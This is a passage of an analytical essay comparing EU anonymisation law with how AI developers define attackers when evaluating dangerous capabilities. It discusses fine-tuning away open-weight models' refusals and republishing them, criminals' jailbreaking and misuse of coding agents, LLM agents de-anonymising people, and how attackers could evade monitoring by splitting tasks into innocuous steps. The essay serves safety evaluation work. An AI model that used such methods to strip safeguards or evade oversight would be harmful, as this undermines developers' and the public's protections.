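The choice of participants also matters. A person who has never held a pipette may fail at an early step that written advice can't fix, and so never reach the later steps where a model could help. Someone with two years of laboratory training could get past the early steps and benefit from that help. CSIS's comparison of an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder suggests that this person might gain more than the novice, but Hong and colleagues did not test anyone like that. Their result is also weak evidence about the stronger models released since,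 or about a model that an expert has fine-tuned for laboratory work.

The effect was much larger in a different study. CSIS reports that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the model would be about 34 per cent. The two studies are compatible, since the models seem to have helped people much more with writing instructions than with carrying them out. A developer who tests only whether novices can write a protocol will overstate what a novice can do alone. But a written protocol might be all that a group with a good technician lacks.

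### Chains of means

European law deals with such groups directly. In *Scania* (2023), independent companies in the vehicle trade wanted information from the truck maker Scania, including vehicle identification numbers. The number itself identifies only a truck, but a company that can reasonably get hold of the registration document can connect it to the owner. The Court of Justice held that the number is then personal data for that company, and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplies it. This was so whether or not Scania could name the owner itself, because it was giving the number to businesses that might be able to.

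The EDPB has turned this into a general rule. One party can use another's means, and the assessor has to judge how likely the whole "chain" is to occur. In the Board's example, a company wants to share data with a business partner. It finds a technique that would identify people, and knows that the partner could not carry it out itself. But the partner could easily hire someone who can, so the technique counts as a means the partner is reasonably likely to use.

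The Board lists the kinds of people and organisations that might form part of a chain:

- the organisation that anonymised the data, and whoever receives it
- rogue employees
- partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours
- investigative journalists, especially if the data concerns public figures
- police and intelligence agencies at home
- foreign intelligence agencies
- unethical companies with large datasets of their own
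- cybercriminals

An assessor does not have to consider all of these every time. The list is useful mainly because its members contribute different knowledge and resources. A neighbour may know when someone went into hospital but lack access to the file and the skill to analyse it. An intelligence agency has money, computers and experts but may not know about the hospital visit, so each might be unable to identify the patient alone.

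Some chains are too unlikely to count. In another of the Board's examples, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses. The patients' friends and relatives know enough to recognise them in it, and a hacker might steal it. But the institute keeps the table under strong security and considers it extremely unlikely that a stolen copy would reach anyone who knows the patients, so it may leave that combination out. If it published the table, the friends and relatives could download it themselves.

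The same distinction helps with AI misuse, because some skills are easier to hire than others. A terrorist group that advertises for a virologist reveals much more about its plans than one that pays a freelance engineer to stop a model refusing requests, since many people want that done for harmless reasons. An evaluator can therefore reasonably assume that an attacker without machine-learning skill can hire someone who has it, while being more cautious about assuming that every attacker can recruit a biologist.

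### One capable team is enough

With open weights, the attacker may not have to hire anyone. Tse and colleagues argue that how their four groups of attackers interact matters more than any group alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, and people without that skill can then download it. Casper and colleagues found thousands of such models, which suggests that this is common.

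The chance that somebody publishes an altered copy grows with the number of people who could. If n teams have the skill, and each independently has a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each team has a 1 per cent chance of publishing a copy with no safeguards. If the teams act independently, the chance that at least one copy appears is about 10 per cent with 10 teams and about 87 per cent with 200. Real teams are not independent, because they share techniques and react to one another. But the example shows why it is not enough to ask whether a typical team would publish a copy, since the chain needs only one team to do so.

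Once a team publishes a fine-tuned model, others can use it without paying for the fine-tuning. The evaluator therefore has to estimate what the most capable team likely to publish could achieve, even if the feared attacker is a student with a laptop. The student may still need to rent hardware to run a very large model, but that takes less money and skill than fine-tuning it.

The altered weights in a downloaded file carry all of the engineer's work, including any biology the engineer managed to train into the model, but they don't provide laboratory skill, a laboratory or materials. For a threshold about biology novices, it therefore makes sense to pair a novice in the laboratory with a skilled stranger who has already prepared the model. Crediting the novice with the stranger's laboratory skills as well would require assuming that the two work together.

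Re-identification has a similar shortcut, because once one person works out who is in a supposedly anonymous file and posts the names online, nobody else needs to repeat the analysis. But each match exposes one particular person, while an altered model can help with many different attacks. So an evaluator has more reason than a privacy regulator to worry about the first skilled person, whose work others can reuse.

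### The firm outside OpenAI's test

OpenAI's test assumes an attacker with a seven-figure budget. This covers the most common kind of re-release, in which someone only removes a model's refusals, but not a more expensive kind. METR's example of a richer party that OpenAI left out of its review is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to use. Such a firm might increase the model's dangerous abilities on purpose or by accident.

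There is a reasonable case for leaving the start-up out. Almost any capable model could become dangerous if somebody put enough money, data and expertise into it, so a test that set no limit on these would fail nearly all of them. A richer firm also has less need for OpenAI's weights. With $100 million to spend, it could train a comparable model itself, if it had the staff, or start from another company's open model. The start-up is also better placed to test the retrained model, because it would know much more about its new training data than OpenAI could have known beforehand.

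These arguments are weaker for a firm with $3 million. It could not afford the $9 million or more of computing needed to train a comparable model from scratch, so the released weights might make its project possible. It also has an ordinary commercial reason to give a model specialised biology training, so it is more plausible that the firm would do this than a terrorist group with the same budget. The firm might also weaken the safeguards unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training.

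Under the legal test, OpenAI could not ignore the start-up merely because it is a separate company. In *Scania*, the manufacturer had to consider what its recipients could do, and in the EDPB's example the company had to consider an expert whom its partner had not yet hired. But OpenAI would not have to assume that the start-up exists. The whole chain of events would have to be reasonably likely, including the start-up choosing this model, making it substantially better at something dangerous, and publishing the weights without adequate tests of its own.

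OpenAI could defensibly leave this out of the fine-tuning experiment, since it had only weeks and could not imitate every possible firm. Leaving it out of the release decision is harder to defend. OpenAI could have estimated how many biology companies retrain open models, how often they publish the weights, and whether they would have done much the same with a rival's model. Rough answers would have shown whether such a firm was a likely user of the model or only a remote possibility. They would also have covered people like those at the start-up, whom a search for malicious attackers tends to miss because they may not wish to harm anybody.

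## Do motive, law and licence terms make an attack unlikely?

A developer can accept that a skilled team could make its model dangerous and still think the risk is small, because few people want to start an epidemic, trying to is a serious crime, and the model's licence forbids it. Companies that hold personal data have made the same three arguments about re-identification, and European regulators have answered all of them.

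### Nobody would want to

In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB cautions assessors against counting "lack of motivation" as a reason to think identification unlikely. Motives are hard to show objectively, and they can change. Some people also identify others without wanting to, by accident, through carelessness, or because outside circumstances force them.

The Board does let assessors consider incentives. They should take into account how far the value of the identified data to the person who identifies it would offset the cost and effort, and what that person would risk. Value is different from sensitivity, since an advertiser might pay to know a person's hobby even though it may be no secret. An assessor can therefore argue that an attack is unlikely because it would cost €50,000 and bring in €500, but not simply because the assessor can't think of anyone who would want to do it.

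An AI evaluator can use the same distinction. A hacker who expects a $2 million ransom can justify spending much more on a model than one who expects $2,000, and someone who fears arrest will avoid easily detected methods that need hundreds of attempts. Terrorists are harder to assess this way, because they may value success for reasons other than money and may not mind being caught. The Board's point about carelessness also applies to a biology start-up that makes a model more dangerous by mistake.

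### It would be illegal

The Court of Justice held in *Breyer* and later cases that assessors can disregard a means if a legal prohibition makes its use very unlikely. The EDPB notes that the parties in those cases were ones the law really did restrain. It accepts a general assumption that people obey the law, but assessors must drop it when there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use unlawful means. The Board gives four examples of such evidence:

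- nobody effectively monitors or enforces the prohibition, or the penalties are too weak to deter
- the gains from breaking the law might outweigh the cost, effort and risk
- poor protection leaves the relevant data especially open to illegal access
- people have broken or got around the prohibition in comparable situations

The Board illustrates this with a media company that wants to give a local authority anonymised information. Nobody can identify the people in it without privileged material on the company's servers. The servers' security is becoming outdated, but the law forbids outsiders to access them. The authority obeys the law, so the information is anonymous for the authority.

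The company also has to consider who might intercept the information in transit. Some of these people are outside the EU and beyond the effective reach of its laws, and hackers have already broken into the systems of this company and other media companies. Anyone able to intercept the shared information could probably also get into the servers and combine it with the data there. The information is not anonymous to them, so the company decides to upgrade its security and then test again.

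The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) describes a meeting at which the Board consulted 115 participants, 61 of them from businesses or business associations. Many thought that only lawful means should count, and several wanted to exclude hacking altogether. Others replied that assessors could not disregard hackers. The Board's presumption is a compromise between these positions. It could still change, because the consultation on the guidelines closed only on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

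The presumption does little to help an AI developer, because a dangerous capability evaluation concerns people who have already decided to commit a serious crime. Someone prepared to release a virus will not be deterred by a rule against altering a model, and most places have no such rule. Downloading an open-weight model and training it to stop refusing harmful requests is generally legal. The crime comes later, when the attacker breaks into a network or tries to make a weapon.

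Criminal law can still deter the people an attacker depends on. A company that makes DNA to order and a laboratory technician looking for work both have a lot to lose by knowingly helping a terrorist.

### They have promised not to

A company that shares data often makes the recipient promise not to identify anyone. The EDPB says assessors should not treat such a promise as a legal prohibition, even if it is binding. The parties can renegotiate a contract or ignore it. Contract terms may support technical protections, but only if the terms are reliable, verifiable and enforceable.

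France's regulator, CNIL, applied similar reasoning shortly before the Board published its draft. On 26 May 2026, CNIL fined IQVIA Operations France, part of a large health-data group, €5 million. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the company ran two databases covering tens of millions of people, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors. Both gave each patient a unique identifier in place of a name and included year of birth, sex and prescriptions. The doctors' database also included diagnoses and family details.

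CNIL imposed the fine for several failures, including weak security and not informing patients properly, but most of the case depended on whether the data was personal. After the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, IQVIA argued that its databases were anonymous, although it had treated them as personal data and obtained CNIL's authorisation on that basis. According to PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5M for health data warehouse breaches* (2026), the company said it could identify patients only by impractical or unlawful means.

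The official who presented the case against IQVIA answered by searching open Facebook groups for people with rare diseases, including one for spinal muscular atrophy, where patients had posted their names, treatment dates and places of care. These details were enough to pick out a particular patient in the pharmacy database within minutes.

IQVIA also argued that it had no intention of identifying patients and that its contracts prohibited doing so. Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that CNIL rejected both arguments. CNIL considered technical capacity relevant, but not intention, and held that a ban in a contract does not make identification "prohibited by law". The judgment in *EDPS v SRB* did not help IQVIA either, because IQVIA had designed the whole process that replaced the names, whereas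 Deloitte, in that case, had only received comments with codes on them.

Stephenson Harwood objects that CNIL never assessed how likely anyone was to use the available means. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning, since Recital 26 refers only to means "reasonably likely to be used". But such an assessment probably would not have changed the result, because the search was free and took minutes, and others with access might not have shared IQVIA's good intentions. PPC Land reports that CNIL also considered an employee who could use legitimate access to reconstruct a relative's treatment history.

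### Licences and usage policies

Developers of open-weight models sometimes attach similar promises. A licence or usage policy may forbid people to use the model for weapons or hacking. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found customised licences with usage rules on 17.8 per cent of the models it examined. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4 per cent, had a separate policy, so only about a fifth of the models carried such terms. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample and mostly used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not allow for restrictions on use. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the Qwen model cards do not mention it.

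Even where there are restrictions, developers may be unable to enforce them. A copyright licence works because the owner could otherwise forbid copying. But copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights are numbers produced by an automated process. They may therefore not qualify, although no court has settled the question. The developer could rely on contract law instead, but someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to the developer's terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that such restrictions "may be built on a house of cards", and that this is regrettable because it could defeat responsible attempts to limit harmful uses.

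Even an enforceable licence would fail the EDPB's other conditions, because the developer cannot verify what people do with the model on their own computers and there is no technical protection for the licence to support. For a model behind an interface, the terms matter to an evaluator only as far as the company enforces them.

### Would attackers bother?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two security researchers at Cisco, make the best case for giving motive more weight. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, they argued that a risk assessment has to estimate how often attackers would use a model's ability and how much harm would follow, as well as test what the model can do.

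They suggest that attackers are likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little skill, or helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

Their main warning against relying on capability alone concerns phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails cheaply. Another monitoring group recorded a sharp drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web domains. If that is right, scammers were limited by a shortage of web addresses rather than by poor writing. Some may prefer badly written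 emails, because an obviously suspicious message puts off everyone except the most gullible.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their framework to attackers who ask a chatbot for help with small technical tasks. They wrote 100 requests based on a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques and phrased them neutrally, as a real attacker probably would. In one, they asked how to search part of a Linux system for API keys, codes that give a program access to an online service. They put the requests to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

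| What the researchers measured | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Agreed to help when the request was neutral | 90–99% |
| Agreed to help when the request revealed the malicious purpose | 64–81% |
| Gave a correct answer to the neutral request | 33–55% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, though these scores alone might alarm a developer. They did so because the help sped up known techniques without enabling attacks on a much larger scale, and users still needed technical knowledge to benefit.

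They are right that capability differs from risk, but the rating rests on their judgement about adoption because they did not observe any attackers. They acknowledge that their framework probably misses important factors, and that a capability with no practical use today could suddenly become useful. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. That is a good reason to study some threats first, but it does little to justify assuming a weaker attacker once a developer has decided to run a test.

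### What criminals have done with AI

Studies of criminal forums give some support to the adoption argument. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found very little successful use of custom-made criminal AI tools. This agreed with an earlier analysis of 160 forum threads, in which people mostly discussed jailbreaking or adopting mainstream products. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) studied a fraud community on Dread, a dark-web forum, and divided its discussions by stage of the crime. AI came up mainly in discussions of tools and abilities. In the stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money, only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI.

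These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they measure only what people discuss, and a fraudster who used a chatbot to write a script has little reason to mention it. Low demand for custom criminal models may also mean that ordinary models are good enough. The most capable groups are also unlikely to describe their methods on a forum.

Some of those groups are known to have used AI. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Later that year it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. In both campaigns the model did much of the hacking itself, rather than only answering small technical questions.

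This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework better than it fits their rating. They warned that automation would be more worrying if it saved labour and let attackers work on a larger scale. They also warned that attackers would move to open-weight models as these caught up, and that developers would then see less of what attackers were doing. Anthropic could detect these campaigns because they ran on its service. Nobody would have had the same view of an attacker using a downloaded model, so a lack of reported cases involving open weights is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

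Fraud statistics are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If only one fraudster in a hundred uses a model, the effect on total fraud may be small, but one group in a hundred using a model to make a biological weapon could cause nearly all the harm.

### What belongs in the attacker specification

A safety evaluator can first measure what a specified attacker could achieve and then estimate how likely such an attack is. Data-protection law has to cover both in one test, because an assessor must decide whether data is anonymous.

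The rarity of the motive should affect only the estimate of risk. In the invented example, the model scored 60 after $1 million of fine-tuning, and it would still score 60 if only three groups in the world would spend that much to cause harm. The evaluator uses the number of groups later, to work out how likely an attack is. But what success is worth to those groups, and what they risk by trying, can affect the specification, because these influence how much they would spend and how many attempts they would dare to make.

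Criminal law reduces the number of people who try, so its deterrent effect also belongs in the estimate of risk. The law can affect the specification only where it limits what a determined attacker can obtain. For example, an evaluator might assume that the attacker cannot openly order a dangerous virus's DNA if there is evidence that suppliers check their orders.

When a model's weights are public, an evaluator should not assume that attackers are any weaker because of the licence terms. The terms may make an accident less likely because, unlike a terrorist, a biology start-up with investors and lawyers has reasons to respect a licence. The evaluator could lower the risk estimate to reflect this if there were evidence that such firms read and follow the terms.

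## How far ahead must the assessment look?

An attacker specification describes what someone can do at a particular date. Techniques improve and prices fall, so a student who cannot carry out an attack today may be able to in two years, even though the released file or model has not changed. Whoever decides on the release has to choose how far ahead to look.

### For as long as the data lasts

Recital 26 requires assessors to consider technological developments but sets no time limit for this. In its 2007 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party based the limit on how long the controller intends to keep the data. A controller that will delete a file after a month only has to consider whether anyone is likely to identify the people in it during that month, while one that will keep the file for ten years has to consider methods that might work in the ninth year.

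This works well for data the controller can delete. A published file has no deletion date, so by the same reasoning the assessor would have to look ahead indefinitely. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines set a limit by counting only "reasonably foreseeable" developments. The Board expects the likelihood of identification to rise over time, as techniques improve and more information about people becomes available. Once that likelihood is no longer insignificant, the data counts as personal again, and the controller is accountable for what it does with the data. The Board therefore recommends periodic reassessment as good practice but does not require it.

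It also recommends safety margins when an assessor has judged each party's own abilities, because those abilities can change suddenly. For example, a leak elsewhere may give someone the extra information they lacked. The Board doesn't say how large the margin should be or how often to reassess. But in one of its examples, the research institute with the table of diagnoses is cautious despite its strong security. It assumes that the table may leak over a long period, and asks what a hacker or an accidental recipient could do with it.

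The Board expects AI agents to reduce even the cost of finding extra information about people, at least where that information is public. An assessor who relied on the information being scattered across the internet may therefore need a larger margin than past experience suggests.

### Identifying people for a few dollars

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how cheap re-identification has become. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An AI agent then searched the web for the person who fitted the description.

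The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer in the rest, so about 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers say the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

These people were easier to find than most because they had published their real names on their profiles, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they posted. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test the agent on Hacker News users who were really trying to hide.

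The researchers tested the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic in December 2025, in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and the researchers judged that it got nine right and two wrong. These figures are less certain because the researchers had to check the matches by hand. The paper appeared in February 2026, about two months after the interviews, and an earlier researcher had already identified six of the scientists. No great advance in technology was needed in that time. Anyone who had considered the interviews safe to publish would have misjudged the means already available, and allowing for future progress would not correct that mistake.

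According to Lermen and colleagues, a skilled investigator would notice the same clues as the agent, and the agent mainly lowers the cost. The standard in *Breyer* is disproportionate effort, and spending $4 is hard to call disproportionate. In 2020, an assessor could have judged correctly that nobody would identify the author of an ordinary forum post because it would take a day's work, but that judgement could be wrong now.

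Cheaper methods still don't make everyone identifiable. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in a large Reddit film community with their comments in smaller ones. When tuned so that 90 per cent of its matches were right, their system found 48 per cent of users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, but only 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one. An assessor therefore has to forecast the cost of an attack separately from how much the data could ever reveal.

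### How Anthropic allowed for later techniques

AI developers face the same problem when people find better ways to use or train an existing model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as better prompts or fine-tuning methods. Anthropic therefore had to allow for expected improvements but not surprising ones. The EDPB makes a similar distinction with the term "reasonably foreseeable".

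Testers also had to forecast informally how much better the model might do by the next full round of tests. Anthropic said it left some safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or altered it through the company's fine-tuning service, but that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

The policy also required a new full assessment once six months' worth of new fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure how much these methods had improved. Its first policy, from 2023, had set the interval at three months. The company lengthened it after finding that teams were spending their time running frequent tests instead of developing better ones. It dropped the fixed sixfold buffer partly because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large a buffer should be.

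Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains neither the exception for surprising advances nor the six-month trigger for retesting. The Risk Reports that replaced them cover every model publicly available at the time, so Anthropic has to reconsider its older models at least twice a year. But it can do so by argument, without retesting them with the latest techniques. Outside readers will have to check when a report's evidence about an older model was gathered.

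### What a finished model can still gain

Version 2.2 linked to a 2023 review by Tom Davidson and colleagues, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, which compared the gains from various techniques with those from using more computing power in the original training. Most of the techniques improved scores on a relevant test more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

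That estimate is now out of date. It drew on published results for much weaker models, and developers have since built several of the techniques into ordinary training. For example, many models now reason step by step without being prompted to. An evaluator who multiplied a 2026 model's score by a factor from 2023 would count some of the improvement twice.

How much extra training improves a model depends on how much the developer has already done, which is probably why it helped the Princeton team's hacking agent but barely improved gpt-oss. Neither team measured how much a released model improves with techniques invented after its release. An evaluator could measure this by testing an open-weight model from 2024 with that year's methods and again with today's.

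Newer models can also help improve an old one. In the chemistry experiment, researchers improved a weaker open model by training it on a stronger model's answers. As stronger models appear, attackers may be able to get better training data than the developer could get when it tested the release.

### Can an agent replace the engineer?

Fine-tuning has usually required someone who can prepare data, run the training and work out why a run failed. If AI agents can do this, an attacker no longer needs to hire that person, and an attacker specification in which a novice cannot fine-tune a model will become outdated.

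METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some evidence about skilled work of this kind. METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot, and people worked alongside the models throughout. It shows that the newer model saved time on a fine-tuning problem, but not that a beginner could use it to carry out malicious fine-tuning. Testing that would mean giving people with no machine-learning experience an agent and an open-weight model, and measuring how many could remove the open-weight model's refusals.

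Agents are improving quickly at related work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023.

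An evaluator should rely more on the finding that time horizons double every few months than on an individual estimate such as 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

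Progress is slower on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, a strong Anthropic model, could fully automate AI research, although it did very well on a task that involves training a small language model quickly.

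When choosing which skills to give the attacker, an evaluator can reasonably assume that AI agents will replace the engineer well before they replace the biologist, because the engineer's work is easier to check. To test whether refusals have been removed, the attacker can put a list of harmful requests to the altered model and count how many it answers. An agent can keep adjusting the training until the count rises. It is much harder to check which biology papers will make a model more useful in a laboratory without doing the experiments.

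A company that runs an agent might detect and stop someone using it for malicious fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues were pessimistic about the equivalent safeguard in their field, because an attacker can split the work into ordinary-looking steps such as summarising and searching. Fine-tuning also consists largely of ordinary steps, and an attacker can run an open-weight agent that nobody monitors.

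The pace may also change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Readers cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, about as much progress now happens in six months as used to happen in a year, so a developer that keeps testing at the same fixed intervals has a smaller safety margin than before.

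### A $1 million attack two years later

Suppose an attack costs $1 million today and the cost halves every six months. It will cost $500,000 after six months, $250,000 after a year, $125,000 after 18 months and $62,500 after two years. In general, if C is today's cost and h is the number of months it takes to halve, the cost after t months is:

C × (1/2)^(t/h)

The result is very sensitive to h, as the table shows for the same $1 million attack.

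| Time for the cost to halve | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 6 months | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| 3.6 months | about $99,000 | about $9,800 |

The last row uses METR's doubling time to illustrate a very fast decline in cost. METR measures the length of tasks, not the cost of attacks, so its figure does not forecast cost. The three assumptions give costs that differ by a factor of about five after one year and about 25 after two.

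Some costs may not fall. If $50,000 of the $1 million pays for laboratory data whose price stays the same, only the other $950,000 shrinks. The attack would then cost about $109,000 after two years instead of $62,500, and it could never cost less than $50,000. An evaluator should therefore forecast the costs of computing, labour and data separately.

How far ahead an evaluator looks can also change the conclusion. In the invented example, the model scored 45 after $100 of fine-tuning. If its score rose with the logarithm of spending, it crossed the danger threshold of 50 at about $2,200. If costs halve every six months, $100 will buy as much in two years as $1,600 buys today, so the model will score about 49.5 then and cross the threshold about three months later. An evaluator would therefore report that the model stays below the threshold for a $100 attacker when looking two years ahead,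 but not when looking three years ahead.

### What a later warning can change

How far ahead a developer has to look depends on what it could do if a later test brought bad news.

| What was released | What the developer or controller can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A file shared under controlled access | End the access, or ask for the file to be deleted | Any copying that has already happened |
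| A published file | Stop distributing it, and publish less next time | Copies that other people hold |
| A model behind an interface | Add filters, restrict the model or withdraw it | Harm already done, or theft of the weights |
| Open weights | Stop distributing them, and warn the people who might have to respond | Copies that other people hold |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company could not immediately meet the required protections for a hosted model, it could block some answers, monitor use more closely or switch to a weaker model for the dangerous subject. If those measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. The company could therefore correct an overly optimistic forecast months after making it.

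Reassessing a model after its weights are released, like reassessing data after publication, can improve later decisions but can't make the original release safer. It is still worth doing, because the developer may then hold back its next model or tell governments and DNA suppliers what to look out for.

### A horizon that a developer could defend

For a hosted model, the assessment has to hold until the developer can test again and act on the result. Under version 2.2, this would have been about seven months, with six for new methods to accumulate and ideally about one for testing and a decision. If attack costs halve every six months, they fall by a little more than half in that time, so the developer would have to test with about $22,000 to cover an attacker with $10,000 throughout the period. It would need a larger margin if it thought someone might steal the weights, because it could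 not withdraw a stolen copy.

Once a model's weights are public, a later test can't undo the release. Under the Working Party's rule, the assessment would have to look ahead for as long as copies exist, which may be forever. If costs kept falling at the same rate, a test would need to cost $160,000 to cover a $10,000 attacker for two years, and about $10 million to cover that attacker for five. The five-year figure is more than the roughly $9 million of computing used to train gpt-oss-120b. If training costs fell just as fast, the attacker could by then train a similar model from scratch, and the old release would hardly matter.

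The developer could reasonably look ahead only to the date when it expects attackers to have an equally useful model from another source, since its own release adds little risk after that. Two years might be more than enough for a model already behind its rivals, but too short for one far ahead in biology. The developer would have to publish the date and its reasons, including how fast it expects costs to fall.

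If each developer assumes that another will release an equally capable model within a year, all of them can justify looking only one year ahead, and together they may release something that none would have released alone. A developer can reduce this danger by counting only models that exist or that another company has firmly announced, and by leaving out its own future releases. It should also check that any rival model it counts is equally dangerous after fine-tuning.

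The exception for "surprising advances" is also harder to justify for open weights. If a new technique makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can still respond, even if late, but it can't do so for weights that people have already downloaded. The margin for open weights therefore has to cover some advances that the developer doesn't expect. A developer that thinks costs will halve every six months could at least check whether it would make the same decision if they halved every four. At that rate, the $1 million attack would cost about $15,600 after two years.

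## Should evaluators assume the worst case or a realistic attacker?

A developer that spends $10 million on testing to account for an attacker with $10,000 today is already close to assuming the worst case. It could go further and consider only what the best-equipped attacker imaginable could do with the model, or it could keep estimating a likely attacker's abilities and accept that the estimate may be wrong. Privacy regulators and statisticians have had to make the same choice.

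### Two ways to test a dataset

The EDPB's 2026 guidelines let organisations test anonymity in two ways. Under the contextual approach, an assessor works out who might get the data and what each of them could do with it. Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores these differences and assumes that if a way to identify someone exists, somebody can use it.

In one of the Board's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers, five of whom work in one team and earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The published figure fails the test under the simplified approach because the internal report exists, but under the contextual approach it fails only for people who can get hold of the report.

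The contextual approach can lead an assessor to call data anonymous when it isn't, because the assessor doesn't know what information somebody else has. A former employee may have kept a copy of the report, for example. The simplified approach avoids this mistake but can make a company treat anonymous data as personal and carry out legal duties it doesn't have.

The Board suggests that an organisation might start with the simplified approach and refine the result. If nobody could be identified even in theory, the data is anonymous and the organisation doesn't have to study each recipient, which the Board considers complex. If the organisation finds a way to identify someone, it switches to the contextual approach and asks who could use that method. In another example, a controller finds that the demographic details in a medical dataset don't identify anyone on their own, but might when combined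 with certain other medical information. The controller then only has to find out who could get that information. The Board also lets organisations go straight to the contextual approach if they can quickly rule out most of the theoretical methods.

Only the contextual approach is the legal standard, so showing that a company's data fails the simplified test does not prove that the company broke the law.

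### The argument over the US census

The US Census Bureau went further than the simplified approach and protected its 2020 census data with a method that assumes nothing about what an attacker knows. Statisticians are still arguing about whether this was justified.

The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks, some with only one resident. It protected people's records by swapping some households between areas and by publishing totals instead of individual records. Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested whether the totals hid the records in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They took 34 sets of tables and searched for lists of individual people that would produce every published total. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fitted when ages were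 grouped. An attacker would therefore know that the list matched the bureau's own file, in which some households had been swapped.

The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers simulated two attackers who could add them. One used data bought from four commercial companies around 2010, and only about 37 per cent of its records matched a census record on person, block, sex and age group. The other represented someone with much better sources, and had the census's own records of where people lived, their sex and their age. The researchers concluded that, in the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, with 95 per cent accuracy.

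Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had objected to an earlier claim by the bureau's researchers that they could re-identify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records. The later result overcomes his objection only for the blocks with one solution.

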